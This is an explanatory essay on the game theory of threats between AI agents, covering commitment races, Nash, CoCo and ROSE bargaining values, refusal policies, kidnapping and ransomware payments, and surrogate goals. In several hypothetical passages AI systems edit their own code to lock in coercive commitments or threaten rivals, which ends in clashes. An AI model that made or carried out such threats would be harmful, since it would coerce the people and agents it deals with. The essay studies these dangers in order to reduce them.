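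If a boulder rolls towards Bob's car, he should swerve, because boulders don't roll at people who swerve any more often than at people who don't. But if Alice turned herself into the equivalent of a boulder because she expected drivers to swerve, the defenders of these theories say Bob should hold his course. To follow this advice, he has to find out whether that is why she became like this. Alice has a strong incentive to hide it, just as she has an incentive to pretend that she wants to harm him for its own sake. She might also send someone else. One participant in the discussion compares this to customer service staff who have no authority to negotiate and whose job is to send complaining customers away with nothing. The defenders would treat the sender as the threatener, which is reasonable if Bob can tell that there is one.

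These theories also have no agreed mathematical version from which the result could be derived. When one participant asked for a formal version that would yield the outcomes the essay describes, another recalled Yudkowsky saying about a year earlier that this was an open problem.

### Commitment races

If the side that commits to a policy first has the advantage, both sides will want to be first. Schelling's example of two binding letters that cross in the post shows how this can go wrong. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that advanced AI systems could face a worse form of this danger.

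His argument concerns agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and therefore give no weight to how a situation arose. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they fear for their reputation, even if the threatener created the danger on purpose. Among such agents, anyone who commits early can largely control the behaviour of those who commit later.

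"Early" here means that an agent knows little about the others' commitments when it makes its own, whatever the actual time. An agent that studies a rival carefully may discover that the rival has already committed, and then find it best to give in. It would have been in a stronger position if it had committed before finding out. So agents have a reason to commit before they have thought very hard, which is when they are most likely to make a bad commitment.

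In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory, and each modifies itself to resist and severely punish bullies. But they disagree about what bullying is. One thinks a demand is bullying if it exceeds what the Nash bargaining solution would give, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different rule for dividing gains. Many years later they meet and go to war, though both had only meant to defend themselves. Anyone who adopts a refusal policy has to specify which demands to refuse, and is therefore making a demand too.

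The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a simpler case. Two AIs want the same resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in their demands before discovering that they add up to 120%.

Neither of them has to be stupid for this to happen. Suppose that an AI that waits will accept 40 if it finds that the other has locked in 60, that they split the resource 50–50 if both wait, and that a clash leaves both with nothing. Let p be the chance that the other AI locks in. Then

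- locking in is worth 60(1 − p)
- waiting is worth 50(1 − p) + 40p

Locking in is better for an AI if p, the chance that the other AI locks in, is below 20%. If each AI thinks p is 10%, both will lock in and clash. They could do better with accurate beliefs. If each locks in exactly 20% of the time, neither can gain by changing its behaviour, and they clash 4% of the time.

Making a clash less destructive doesn't necessarily help, because it makes the AIs more willing to lock in. If each AI would still get 30 after a clash, locking in is better whenever p is below 50%. When each locks in half the time, they clash in 25% of cases and lose a combined 40 in each clash, for an average loss of 10. The average loss was only 4 when a clash destroyed everything.

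People rarely end up in such situations, but Kokotajlo doesn't think this should reassure us, partly because people find it hard to bind themselves. A friend of his used to threaten, as a toddler, to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, and he asks how that would have gone if she could have made credible commitments at will. An AI might do this by editing its own code. AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against, and may care less about their reputations if they don't expect to meet many other powerful agents. And people do make brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially where nobody is in charge. Still, he says he is not certain that commitment races are a big problem, and he doesn't claim that disaster is the default outcome.

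### Ways out of the race

An agent could wait to commit until it understands its situation. In the example above, two AIs that wait get 50 each. But if one of them is sure that the other will wait, it would rather lock in 60. Kokotajlo likewise thinks that all the agents would benefit if they learned more before committing, but that each benefits from committing sooner than the rest.

A rule could impose the delay on everyone. Commitments would be provisional at first, and when the delay ended, each agent would confirm or withdraw its commitment after seeing what the others had done. Two AIs that had both demanded 60 would then have a chance to back down. However, each might commit in advance to confirming its demand whatever happens, which would start a new race to force the other to withdraw. The rule would also have to stop agents from making binding commitments outside the procedure,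 and an advocate of a single controller will ask who would enforce this.

Conditional commitments don't need an enforcer if agents can read each other's commitments. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an AI that commits to cooperate in this game if and only if the other player has committed to the same strategy. If both do this, both cooperate, and neither can exploit the other. DiGiovanni points out that this works because the players already agree on which outcome to aim for. In bargaining, each may insist on a different outcome, even if both outcomes are better than fighting.

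In the 60% case, suppose an AI demands 60% but will accept 50% from any rival whose commitment contains the same clause. Two such AIs share the resource equally, even if they committed at the same moment. But if one of them meets a rival that has locked in 60% without the clause, they will fight. The first AI could add a clause accepting 40% from such rivals, but then rivals would have a reason to leave out the original clause. Two AIs might also fail to recognise each other's clauses if these differ slightly, even though each sincerely offers what it considers a fair split.

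Updateless agents never have to fear learning something, because they can always act as their earlier selves would have wanted. This may give them less need to hurry into commitments, and DiGiovanni accepts that it may prevent careless ones that ignore some basic possibility. But each agent still has an incentive to make its own demand depend as little as possible on the other's demand. If two updateless agents both refuse to be influenced, each still has to guess whether the other will give way, and they can clash if they started with different beliefs about that.

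In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider agents that commit to a policy before some important possibility has occurred to them. They suggest that such an agent should be willing to revise its policy when it thinks of something new. It should ask what beliefs it ought to have started with if it had thought of the possibility then, and follow the policy that would have been best given those beliefs.

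They illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. One driver, Bob, has to choose a policy, and the other predicts him perfectly. Bob gets 0 if only she swerves, −1 if only he does, and −10 if they crash. If she is sane, she will swerve when she sees that he never will, but if she is crazy, she will drive straight on whatever he does. Never swerving therefore gives Bob an expected payoff of −10 times the chance that she is crazy, while swerving if she doesn't gives him −1. So he should be ready to swerve if he thinks the chance that she is crazy is more than one in ten.

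Suppose Bob has never considered that a driver might be crazy, and has decided never to swerve. He sees another driver coming straight at him, realises that she might be crazy, and decides that he should have put the chance above one in ten from the start. Because he is open-minded, he acts on this revised belief and swerves. This saves him if she is crazy, but a sane driver who foresees his reasoning can drive straight at him to make him think she might be crazy. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be both the best by the agent's revised beliefs and safe from this kind of manipulation. They prefer the first property and accept that such agents will sometimes be exploited. A threatener therefore has some reason to look crazy, or to become so.

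More confident solutions have also had trouble. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay about artificial superintelligence, originally argued that an agent could easily resist influence by committing before it simulated its rival. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and made a narrower claim instead, that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from causing a disaster. That would still be useful because many clashes might involve demands that add up to only slightly more than the total available.

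### Threateners whom refusal does not deter

Even if Bob commits first, some threateners will go ahead. Alice may misread his policy, as she does when she believes he refuses 80% of the time. She may also have trouble predicting how he will classify her demand. If he refuses extortion but accepts hard bargaining, she might make an offer that she considers hard bargaining but he treats as a threat.

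Bob can misread Alice too. Wolitzky (2022), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, studies a game in which one player takes a share of something, and the other sees only roughly how much she has taken before deciding whether to accept or fight. One of his examples is a country that builds installations on a contested island, and its rival can't be sure whether they are civilian or military. If the second player always accepted, the first would take so much that he would be better off fighting. So he has to fight whenever her share looks too big, and sometimes he will fight over a share he would have accepted had he seen it clearly.

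In Wolitzky's model, this happens even though both players know each other's preferences. The risk depends on how clearly the second player sees the claim. If his errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of a tenth of the total at stake, he fights about 5% of the time in the most peaceful equilibrium that involves any agreement. If the standard deviation is half the total, he fights about 30% of the time. Repetition can help if both players see the same evidence of what she took, because he can then set a limit and both will know when that evidence exceeds it. But in a version where the first fight leads to permanent conflict, the chance that they are in conflict approaches 100% over time. So if the parties cannot make peace again, even a small risk of misunderstanding could matter a great deal in a very long future.

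A different problem arises if Alice enjoys hurting Bob. Suppose she gets 1 from punishing him but has to spend 2 on preparing the threat, whether or not he pays. If she demands 10 and he refuses with probability q, she expects 10(1 − q) + q − 2, which is positive until q reaches about 89%. Refusal can still deter her, because she would lose 1 if he were certain to refuse. If she got 3 from punishing him, she would attack him with or without a demand. She would then be an aggressor, and he would need a defence other than refusal.

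Alice may also want a reputation of her own, for carrying out threats. The extortionist in an earlier example punished one of her twenty targets to frighten the rest. In the present example, punishing Bob costs Alice 1, so it is worth it if it gives her more than a one in ten chance of getting 10 from someone who would otherwise have refused. Bob then cannot deter her, however often he refuses. She may even prefer to threaten someone she knows will refuse, since the others would learn less from seeing him pay.

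Punishing Bob to impress the other targets works only if they might give in. If they are all visibly committed to refusing, the punishment is a pure loss for Alice again. The targets therefore protect each other by refusing, but each is tempted to give in quietly when his own turn comes. Alice may also feel that she has to punish a known refuser, in case her other targets conclude that anyone who refuses will get away with it. She could safely spare him if she convinced them that he is different, so his safety depends partly on what they believe.

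### Kidnapping and ransomware

Governments that refuse to pay kidnappers hope to make their citizens less attractive targets. This works only if kidnappers know the nationality of the people they are taking. If they seize whichever foreigner is at hand, their expected income depends on how often governments refuse overall. Suppose that one country in ten refuses and the rest pay, and that their citizens are equally easy to capture. A kidnapper can still expect a ransom for nine captives in ten. The refusing country has lowered his income by only a tenth, and its own citizens suffer for it because they are the ones he doesn't release.

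It is hard to tell from the number of kidnappings whether refusing to pay works. A country whose citizens are rarely kidnapped may just have few citizens in dangerous places. Families and employers may pay secretly while their government refuses, so kidnappers may be refused less often than the official policy implies. A government may also harden its policy because kidnappings have increased, which would make refusal look harmful in the data even if it helped. If payments do encourage further kidnappings, that is a stronger reason for countries to refuse jointly than for one country to refuse alone.

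Ransomware gangs, who encrypt a victim's files and demand money for the key, can carry out their threat even more cheaply, by leaving the files locked. Their main cost is the attack, which they have already paid for by the time a victim refuses. If an attack costs $5,000 and the demand is $100,000, attacks are profitable as long as more than 5% of victims pay. If the share of victims who pay fell from 80% to 40%, the gang's average profit would drop from $75,000 to $35,000 per attack, and it would still have good reason to continue. Falling payment rates are therefore weak evidence that refusal is deterring attacks. Victims may be refusing more often because they have better backups.

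A legal ban on paying attackers is meant to raise the refusal rate among all victims at once, so that no victim suffers for refusing while others pay. Its effect depends on how many victims obey it. If the ban covers only some victims, such as public bodies, its effect also depends on whether attackers can tell who is covered. Hospitals might suffer badly under a ban that attackers don't notice.

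Making it easier to pay can have the opposite effect. *Ransomware negotiation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) models the bargaining that follows an attack. The attacker doesn't know how much the data is worth to the victim, and the victim doesn't know the lowest ransom the attacker would accept, so they may negotiate for a long time while the victim's business stands still. The paper proposes an automated procedure that lets the two sides agree quickly on a ransom without revealing either figure. This would help someone who has already been attacked, but if it led more victims to reach a deal, attacks would become more attractive unless ransoms also fell.

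AI systems that can prove what policy they follow would avoid some of these difficulties. A traveller can't easily convince a kidnapper that nobody will pay for him, so the kidnapper judges him by what has happened with similar hostages. An AI that could prove to each potential threatener that it won't give in would benefit from its own policy. It would also find it easier to keep to that policy than a government facing televised appeals from a hostage's family.

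But a threatener with the same abilities would be more dangerous than a kidnapper. Kidnappers can usually lower their demands or release a captive when they see that no money is coming, whereas an AI bound to its threat might have to carry it out. Gangs also attack many victims for modest sums, so what they learn from one case can affect the next. Two powerful AIs might face each other over a single enormous threat, with no later cases in which having refused could help. The police also make it riskier for kidnappers to carry out their threats, but in a multipolar future the threatener may be too powerful for anyone to arrest.

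## Bargaining rules designed to give threats no leverage

Someone who refuses bad demands still needs a standard for deciding which deals to accept. The best-known standards in game theory would be bad for Bob because they give more to whoever can do more damage. Several writers have looked for a standard that doesn't reward the ability to do damage.

### Why standard theory rewards threats

Suppose Alice and Bob can share 100 if they agree on how to divide it. Their payoffs are transferable, meaning that either can pay the other and one side's loss is exactly the other's gain. If they fail to agree, Alice gets a and Bob gets b. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the division that maximises the product of their gains over this disagreement point. With transferable payoffs, the two gains come out equal. Agreement creates a surplus of 100 − a − b, and each side gets half of it on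 top of what disagreement would have brought, so Alice gets

a + (100 − a − b)/2 = (100 + a − b)/2

Nash's original theory took the disagreement point as given. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended it to cases where the parties can make threats. Each side first commits to what it will do if there is no agreement. Those commitments fix a and b, and the parties then divide the surplus as before. In an earlier version for the RAND Corporation, Nash (1950) derived the solution both from general properties that a solution ought to have and from a model of the negotiation.

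If neither side can do any harm, a and b are both 0 and Alice gets 50. Now suppose she can commit to taking an action if the talks fail, and that this action would make her lose 1 and Bob lose 41. Her share rises to (100 − 1 + 41)/2 = 70. Because they reach an agreement, she gains the extra 20 without carrying out the threat. A threat that would make her lose c and Bob lose h raises her share by (h − c)/2, so she should make any threat that would hurt him more than her.

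If Bob acquires the same weapon, a and b both become −42 and each side gets 50 again, but a breakdown would now leave each of them 42 worse off than if neither had the weapon. This doesn't matter in Nash's model, where talks never break down, but it matters a great deal if private information or incompatible commitments can stop the parties from agreeing.

### The CoCo value

*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) presents a related rule, the cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value, which splits a game into two parts. In the cooperative part, each player receives the average of the two players' payoffs, so both want the largest possible total. In the competitive part, each player receives half the amount by which her payoff exceeds the other's, so each wants to beat the other by as much as possible. A player's CoCo value is the highest payoff available in the cooperative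 part plus the payoff she can guarantee herself in the competitive part.

Their main example has two hot-dog sellers, here called Alice and Bob. Each chooses to sell at either an airport, where people will buy 40 hot dogs, or a beach, where people will buy 100. If both choose the same place, they split the customers equally. Alice makes a $1 profit on each hot dog and Bob makes $2. The table lists Alice's profit first.

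| | Bob at the airport | Bob at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice at the airport** | 20, 40 | 40, 200 |
| **Alice at the beach** | 100, 80 | 50, 100 |

Alice and Bob together earn the most, 240, when Alice goes to the airport and Bob to the beach, and half of that is 120. In the competitive part, both go to the beach, where Bob earns 50 more than Alice. Half of that difference is 25, so Alice gets 120 − 25 = 95 and Bob gets 120 + 25 = 145. To reach these amounts, Alice goes to the airport and earns 40, and Bob pays her 55.

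Nash's formula gives the same answer if the disagreement point is both sellers at the beach. Kalai and Kalai show that the main theories of bargaining with threats agree in games like this, with two players, transferable payoffs and no secrets. These theories include threats by design. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, describe the many-player version as a measure of what each player's position is worth, including her ability to threaten the others.

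That seems reasonable for the hot-dog sellers, since both would go to the beach anyway if they couldn't agree. But Diffractor points out in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that the CoCo value rewards people for inventing nastier ways to hurt each other. If Alice gains an option that she doesn't care about and that Bob would pay $1,000 to avoid, she can demand $500 for leaving it unused.

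The CoCo value is the only rule that satisfies six particular conditions, so a rule that resists threats must violate at least one of them. Diffractor rejects the condition that having more options never reduces a player's value. In Chicken, a driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. If she had a steering wheel, the opponent could ask her to swerve some of the time. Similarly, Bob might pay a lot to someone who was going to harm him through no one's fault, but that doesn't mean he should pay someone who could easily do something else.

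Diffractor's first remedy was to change the disagreement point. Each side's fallback would have to be its best response to the other's, so neither could choose a fallback just to hurt the other. More precisely, the fallbacks would form a correlated equilibrium, a version of Nash equilibrium in which players can coordinate using a shared random signal. In the split of 100, Alice would lose 1 by harming Bob after the talks fail, so her threat can't be her fallback, and she gets 50. However, many games have a large number of such equilibria, and Diffractor had no principled way to choose one. It was also unclear how to value a coalition in games with more than two players.

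One reader defended the CoCo value, arguing that agents can choose any policy, including never swerving, so it isn't absurd to expect a harsh fallback. The reader suggested using whatever actually happens when talks fail as the fallback, but nobody learns what that is if the talks always succeed. Changing the rule also gives Alice a new incentive to alter her own preferences before the talks so that the equilibrium favours her.

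### The ROSE value

Diffractor's later proposal is the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. With two players and transferable payoffs, it works as follows.

1. Suppose Alice moves first. She chooses an action, knowing that Bob will respond with whatever is best for him. She can pay him to respond differently, but must leave him at least as well off as his own best response would. She chooses the action that leaves her with the most, and S_A is that amount.
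2. Let T be the largest total the two could achieve. Bob proposes that they achieve it, gives Alice S_A, and keeps T − S_A.
3. Now suppose Bob moves first. By the same steps he gets S_B, and Alice gets T − S_B.
4. Each player's ROSE value is the average over the two orders.

Alice's value is therefore (T + S_A − S_B)/2. This looks like Nash's formula, but with S_A and S_B in place of a and b. These are the amounts each side could extract from someone who just looks after his own interests.

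In the hot-dog game, T is 240. If Alice moves first, she goes to the beach. Bob would join her there and earn 100, so she pays him 20 to go to the airport, where he earns 80. She keeps 80, so Bob gets the other 160 once they switch to the best arrangement. If Bob moves first, he also goes to the beach. Alice would join him there and earn 50, so he pays her 10 to go to the airport, where she earns 40, and he keeps 190. Averaging the two orders gives Alice (80 + 50)/2 = 65 and Bob (160 + 190)/2 = 175.

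If Alice is given a button that destroys 100 of Bob's income at no cost to her, her CoCo value rises from 95 to 145, but her ROSE value doesn't change. If she moves first and presses the button, Bob's best response brings him 100 less, so she can pay him less, but the total is also 100 lower and she still keeps 80. If Bob moves first, she gains nothing by pressing it.

Diffractor proves that this holds in general. In what Diffractor calls a destruction game, every player also has buttons that destroy any amount of the others' payoffs up to some limit. Everyone's ROSE value is the same as in the game without buttons, however high the limits are and even if only one player has a powerful button.

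What each side would get without a deal can still affect the result under this rule. In the split of 100, suppose that each side's share must be between 0 and 100. Whoever moves first can ask for everything, so each side gets 50 on average, whether disagreement would give both sides 0 or give Alice −1 and Bob −41. But if Bob could earn 30 elsewhere, Alice could ask for at most 70 when moving first, and her average would fall to 35, which is also what Nash's formula gives her. A good alternative therefore helps Bob under both rules, while Alice's ability to harm him helps her only under Nash's.

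Diffractor also wanted the rule to waste nothing, to give each player at least what she could guarantee herself alone, and to give the same result when someone adds an option that merely duplicates existing ones. Small changes in payoffs should have only small effects on the result, which rules out an obvious simpler rule where the fallback is each side doing what it likes best and the surplus is split equally. If Bob were almost indifferent between two actions, one of which would lower Alice's payoff by 100, a tiny change in his preferences could change her fallback payoff by 100 and her final payoff by 50.

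In the special case where only Bob can act and Alice can only pay him, Diffractor shows that this rule is the only one that meets a short list of such conditions, including resistance to threats. There is no equally convincing proof for two players who can both act, which makes it harder to argue that everyone should converge on this rule. With more than two players, the rule averages over every possible order of play. A simpler version that pitted teams against each other could leave a player worse off than she would be on her own, so she would have no reason to take part.

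### Where the ROSE value falls short

The theorem covers buttons that do the same damage whatever the target does. Most threats are conditional, and Diffractor concedes that these can still benefit the person making them. Suppose Alice, moving first, goes to the beach and sets her button to fire only if Bob comes there too. His best response is now to go to the airport and earn 80, so she doesn't need to pay him and keeps 100 instead of 80. Her average rises from 65 to 75.

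| What Alice can do to Bob | CoCo value (Alice, Bob) | ROSE value (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95, 145 | 65, 175 |
| Destroy 100, whatever he does | 145, 95 | 65, 175 |
| Destroy 1,000, whatever he does | 595, −355 | 65, 175 |
| Destroy 1,000, either always or only if he goes to the beach | 595, −355 | 75, 165 |

Although Alice gains from the conditional threat, a bigger button wouldn't help her. A threat of any damage above 20 is enough to keep Bob away from the beach, and moving first can never bring her more than 100, the most she could earn in the original game without being paid. Under the CoCo value, by contrast, every extra dollar of damage brings her another 50 cents. The ROSE value thus removes the incentive to build ever more destructive weapons, which is much of the danger of threats in the argument for a single controller, but it doesn't remove the incentive to have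 a weapon.

The rule also does nothing about harm that Alice would enjoy or profit from. If she would gain 10 by robbing Bob, the rule treats robbery as an ordinary option and has him pay her 10 not to do it. One of Diffractor's readers found this reasonable, since she could have had the 10 anyway. But Alice still has an incentive to acquire, or fake, a taste for harming Bob.

Another reader objected that the rule would ruin an honest baker. Suppose Bob has baked a loaf that he can either give to Alice or throw away. The loaf is worth nothing to him, so Alice only has to pay him a cent. If Bob phoned her before baking and told her the ingredients cost $1, she would agree to pay $1.01. If there were only a 50% chance that she would want the loaf, she could promise to pay $2.02 if she did. Bob would then cover his costs on average, but his average profit would still be a cent, however much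 Alice values the loaf.

The result depends on how one describes the game. If a sale requires both sides to agree on a price, and the loaf is worth $4 to Alice, the ROSE value sets the price at $2. But if Bob can only hand over the loaf or bin it, he gets almost nothing. "I will bin this unless you pay me" has the form of a threat, so a rule that gives no weight to such statements will sometimes take away an honest seller's bargaining power too.

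Without transferable payoffs, even two players can face several outcomes that satisfy the ROSE conditions, and Diffractor hasn't proved that every game has at least one. All such outcomes are at least as good for both players as tossing a coin to decide who gets their favourite outcome, with the loser free to walk away. But Alice and Bob may still prefer different ones. Diffractor suggests that they bargain over which to choose, and keep bargaining within the narrower range left after each round. It is uncertain how to do this with more than two players. A reader also objected that a stubborn player could threaten to wreck everything over the last small difference.

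Diffractor announced a stronger rule for handling conditional threats, found that it had the same weakness, and then reported another that provably avoids it, though much work remains. Kalai and Kalai extended the CoCo value to players with private information about the game, but Diffractor lists the same extension of the ROSE value as an open problem. Private information is one of the main reasons rational agents carry out threats, so a rule that assumes there is none can't yet replace a refusal policy.

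### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

A simpler approach lets each side keep its own view of what is fair. Suppose Bob thinks 50 each is fair and Alice offers him 30, keeping 70. If he always accepts such offers, she will keep making them. If he always refuses, he gets nothing, even when she sincerely thinks her offer is fair. He can instead accept with a probability just under 50/70, or about 71%. Alice then gets slightly less than 50 on average, so she would do better by offering him half.

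| Alice keeps | Bob accepts with probability just under | Bob's average payoff | Deals that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 90.9% | 40.9 | 9.1% |
| 60 | 83.3% | 33.3 | 16.7% |
| 70 | 71.4% | 21.4 | 28.6% |
| 90 | 55.6% | 5.6 | 44.4% |

The idea goes back to Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, which came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The original version does not use probabilities. Two agents who can read each other's code play a Prisoner's Dilemma four times. Each gets 8 in total if both always defect and 12 if both always cooperate. Alice offers a plan that would give Bob 9 and her 14. Bob should refuse, even though 9 is more than 8, because otherwise anyone who can read his code will offer him only 9.

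Alice may honestly believe that 11 for Bob and 13 for her is fair. Bob still shouldn't accept this, since it would reward her for believing it. He could accept 10 for himself and 11 for her, because she would then get less than the 12 she would get from the deal he considers fair. Yudkowsky's principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than they would under a fair one. An online commenter, shlomi, gives a version with probabilities. If $10 each is fair and the offer is $15 for the proposer and $4 for the responder, the responder should accept just under two-thirds of the time.

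The rule is wasteful when the two sides sincerely disagree about what is fair. If Alice keeps 55 because she thinks it fair, about 9% of their deals fail. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's proposal, Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful alternative, in which each side receives what the other considers fair. Alice would get 50 and Bob 45, wasting 5 instead of about 9.

Under Armstrong's version, though, Alice gets 50 whatever she says is fair. She could threaten Bob by saying she will claim 90 as her fair share, which would leave him with 10 without reducing her own payoff. One commenter noted that even a small penalty for overclaiming would prevent this. Yudkowsky had a related worry that if overclaiming carries no penalty and a few people will give in to it, everyone has a reason to adopt a self-serving standard, and two people with opposite standards will then destroy a great deal of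 value.

Both versions assume that Alice loses something if a deal fails. Yudkowsky warns that Bob must take her other opportunities into account. If she can go next door and make the same offer to someone else, an occasional refusal hardly affects her. If she can expect 50 or more elsewhere, an offer that leaves her 70 is profitable at any probability of acceptance above zero.

The rule also hurts Bob badly if a breakdown is much worse for him than for Alice. Suppose she again keeps 55, but a failed deal leaves her with 0 and him with a loss of 1,000. He still has to refuse about 9% of the time, so he loses 50 on average, whereas he would gain 45 by always accepting. Like any refusal, this is worthwhile only if it deters enough unfair offers.

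*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) extends Yudkowsky's idea to any number of players by giving each one a set of outcomes in which she doesn't feel exploited. With more than two players, Bob must also decide whether to agree to a deal in which Alice does better than is fair at a third player's expense. A commenter had already raised this question with Yudkowsky.

### Agreeing on what is fair

Yudkowsky assumes that some method for finding the fair outcome exists and calls it "magical". He hoped that working out how to use such a method would show what it should be. One obstacle is that payoffs have no natural common scale. Multiplying all of Alice's payoffs by ten would not change her preferences, but it would change what counts as an equal split. Transferable payoffs avoid the problem by measuring everything in money, but this may not help two AI systems that value entirely different things. Alice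 can also lie about her payoffs, and Shlomi thinks any bargaining method that secures all the available gains is vulnerable to this.

Bob could reduce the number of failed deals by revising his idea of fairness after hearing Alice's. But if he does this readily, she has a reason to exaggerate how much she thinks is fair. Yudkowsky therefore advises against adjusting concessions in a way that rewards skewed claims.

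Two players can reach the ROSE value by each applying a self-serving standard of fairness, even though it was meant to be a standard that both could recognise as neutral. In the hot-dog game, Alice thinks it fair that she should move first, so she refuses to let Bob have more than 160. Bob thinks it fair that he should move first, so he refuses to let Alice have more than 50. These limits would waste 30 of the 240 available. If they split that 30 equally, Alice gets 65 and Bob gets 175, which are their ROSE values.

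But Alice has no reason to accept that standard if she prefers the CoCo value, which gives her 95 even without a weapon. Suppose she insists on 95 while Bob thinks she should get 65, and that if the talks fail, both will go to the beach, where she would earn 50. To keep her average earnings below 65, Bob has to accept less than a third of the time. More than two-thirds of their deals then fail, and each failure costs the pair 90. Together they lose over 60 on average, a quarter of what they could have earned, although neither has threatened the other and both are following mathematically defensible rules.

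## Surrogate goals: redirecting threats to a harmless target

A target who refuses to give in to threats hopes that nobody will threaten him, but he can suffer badly if someone does. Surrogate goals are meant to limit the harm from threats that people make anyway. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that Bob doesn't care about but gives to an agent acting for him. If the agent cares enough about this goal, Alice can get as much by threatening it as by threatening Bob himself, and Bob loses nothing if she threatens it and follows through.

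Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), according to CLR's list of research on the subject, *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann heard about it from him and named it in a blog post the following year. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines someone who values his life more than his money, so an extortionist can get the money by threatening to kill him. The target changes his own values so that he also dreads the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. The extortionist can now threaten to make such a sphere instead. If the target refuses and the extortionist follows through, the result is a useless sphere rather than a death.

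Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea as a safeguard against an AI that ends up maximising what its designers dislike. If the designers had made a worthless object count as the worst outcome, such an AI would produce that object instead. He thought the safeguard would fail, for a reason that also applies to threats.

Few people can make themselves fear something as harmless as a sphere, so Baumann expects surrogate goals to be more useful for AI systems, which could have one from the start. He suggests that people's anger at the burning of flags or holy books may work a little like a surrogate goal, standing in for the success of their country or religion, but he calls this debatable and doubts that anyone planned it.

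### How a surrogate deflects a threat

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more everyday example. Alice wants Bob to leave the local market, and threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking his business if he stays. Bob has handed such decisions to an AI agent. He tells it to care about Alice burning $100 exactly as much as about her spending $100 on the adverts. She can now threaten to burn $100 instead. The agent may still give in. But if it refuses and she follows through, she loses $100 and Bob's business is unharmed.

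This works only if burning the money costs Alice as much as the adverts would and the agent is as likely to give in to one threat as to the other. Alice would stick to the adverts if burning money were more expensive or less effective. If it were cheaper or more effective, she would switch, but Bob would attract more threats or pay more often. Alice must also believe that the agent cares about the burning, and the burning must be harmless to Bob, which it would not be if he hoped to inherit her money.

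In the earlier numerical example, Alice demands 10. If she carries out her threat, she loses 1 and Bob loses 50. Suppose she always follows through, and Bob's agent refuses half the time.

| | Alice threatens Bob himself | Alice threatens the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays | Alice 10, Bob −10 | Alice 10, Bob −10 |
| The agent refuses | Alice −1, Bob −50 | Alice −1, Bob 0 |
| Average | Alice 4.5, Bob −30 | Alice 4.5, Bob −5 |

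With the surrogate goal, Bob's average loss falls from 30 to 5, but Alice's average gain stays at 4.5. She therefore has as much reason to threaten him as before, and he still pays her half the time. To deter her by removing that gain, he would have to refuse more than 91% of the time. Baumann accepts that surrogates do not stop extortionists from taking resources or becoming more powerful by doing so.

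Surrogates therefore weaken one premise of the argument for a single controller, that executed threats destroy a disproportionate amount of value. In the earlier example where executed threats reduced the value of the future to −0.01, surrogates that deflected all of them would raise it to 0.99, because only the wasted resources would be lost. But surrogates don't stop people who refuse to extort anyone from gradually losing their resources to those who do.

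A surrogate goal also leaves Alice's gain from threats unchanged, so she has less reason to punish Bob for adopting it. If he commits to refusing instead, he makes her worse off, and she may want to punish him to discourage others from doing the same. Baumann points out that she would aim this punishment at what Bob really values, and suggests adopting a surrogate before considering tougher policies, so that the surrogate also absorbs any punishment for those. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, another advantage is that Bob doesn't have to work out whether Alice is likely to threaten him. He would have to if he offered her a fixed sum to leave him alone, since the right sum depends on what she would otherwise do.

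Bob can also combine the two approaches. Suppose his agent would refuse 95% of real threats in any case, which is enough to deter anyone who understands the policy. If a threatener misreads the policy, Bob would lose 48 on average without a surrogate, but only 0.5 if she targets the surrogate.

### Why Alice might still threaten Bob himself

If the two threats are equally good for Alice, she has no reason to prefer the harmless one. If she chose by tossing a coin, Bob would lose 17.5 on average. He could have his agent care slightly more about the surrogate, so that the agent pays 52% of the time when she threatens the surrogate and 50% when she threatens him. She then gets 4.72 on average by threatening the surrogate, and he loses 5.2. But this makes threats slightly more profitable. Someone who has to spend 4.6 to prepare a threat would previously have left Bob alone, but will now threaten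 the surrogate.

Alternatively, the agent could become slightly less willing to give in to real threats. If it pays 48% of the time when Alice threatens Bob himself and 50% when she threatens the surrogate, she prefers to threaten the surrogate and gains no more than before. Oesterheld and colleagues note that this can backfire if she ignores the surrogate, perhaps through incompetence, because the agent is now less likely to give in to a threat that can really hurt Bob. In the example, his average loss would rise only from 30 to 30.8, but if the punishment caused him a loss of 5,000 instead of 50, the average would rise by about 100.

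A tiny incentive is enough if each side knows everything about the other, but Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* explains that it may not be enough otherwise. For example, Alice may own a newspaper without Bob knowing, and so be able to run adverts for almost nothing. To be fairly sure that she prefers to threaten the surrogate, Bob has to make it considerably easier to threaten, which weakens his bargaining position.

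Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, calculates this trade-off. Let T be the harm to Bob if Alice carries out a threat against him, and let p be the chance that she ends up carrying out a threat at all. The surrogate then saves Bob, on average,

p × T × (chance that the surrogate is cheaper for Alice to attack)

Bob's loss comes from bargaining. If Alice would lose less by carrying out a fully credible threat against the surrogate than against the original target, she can extract half of the difference from Bob under Nash's rule for dividing gains.

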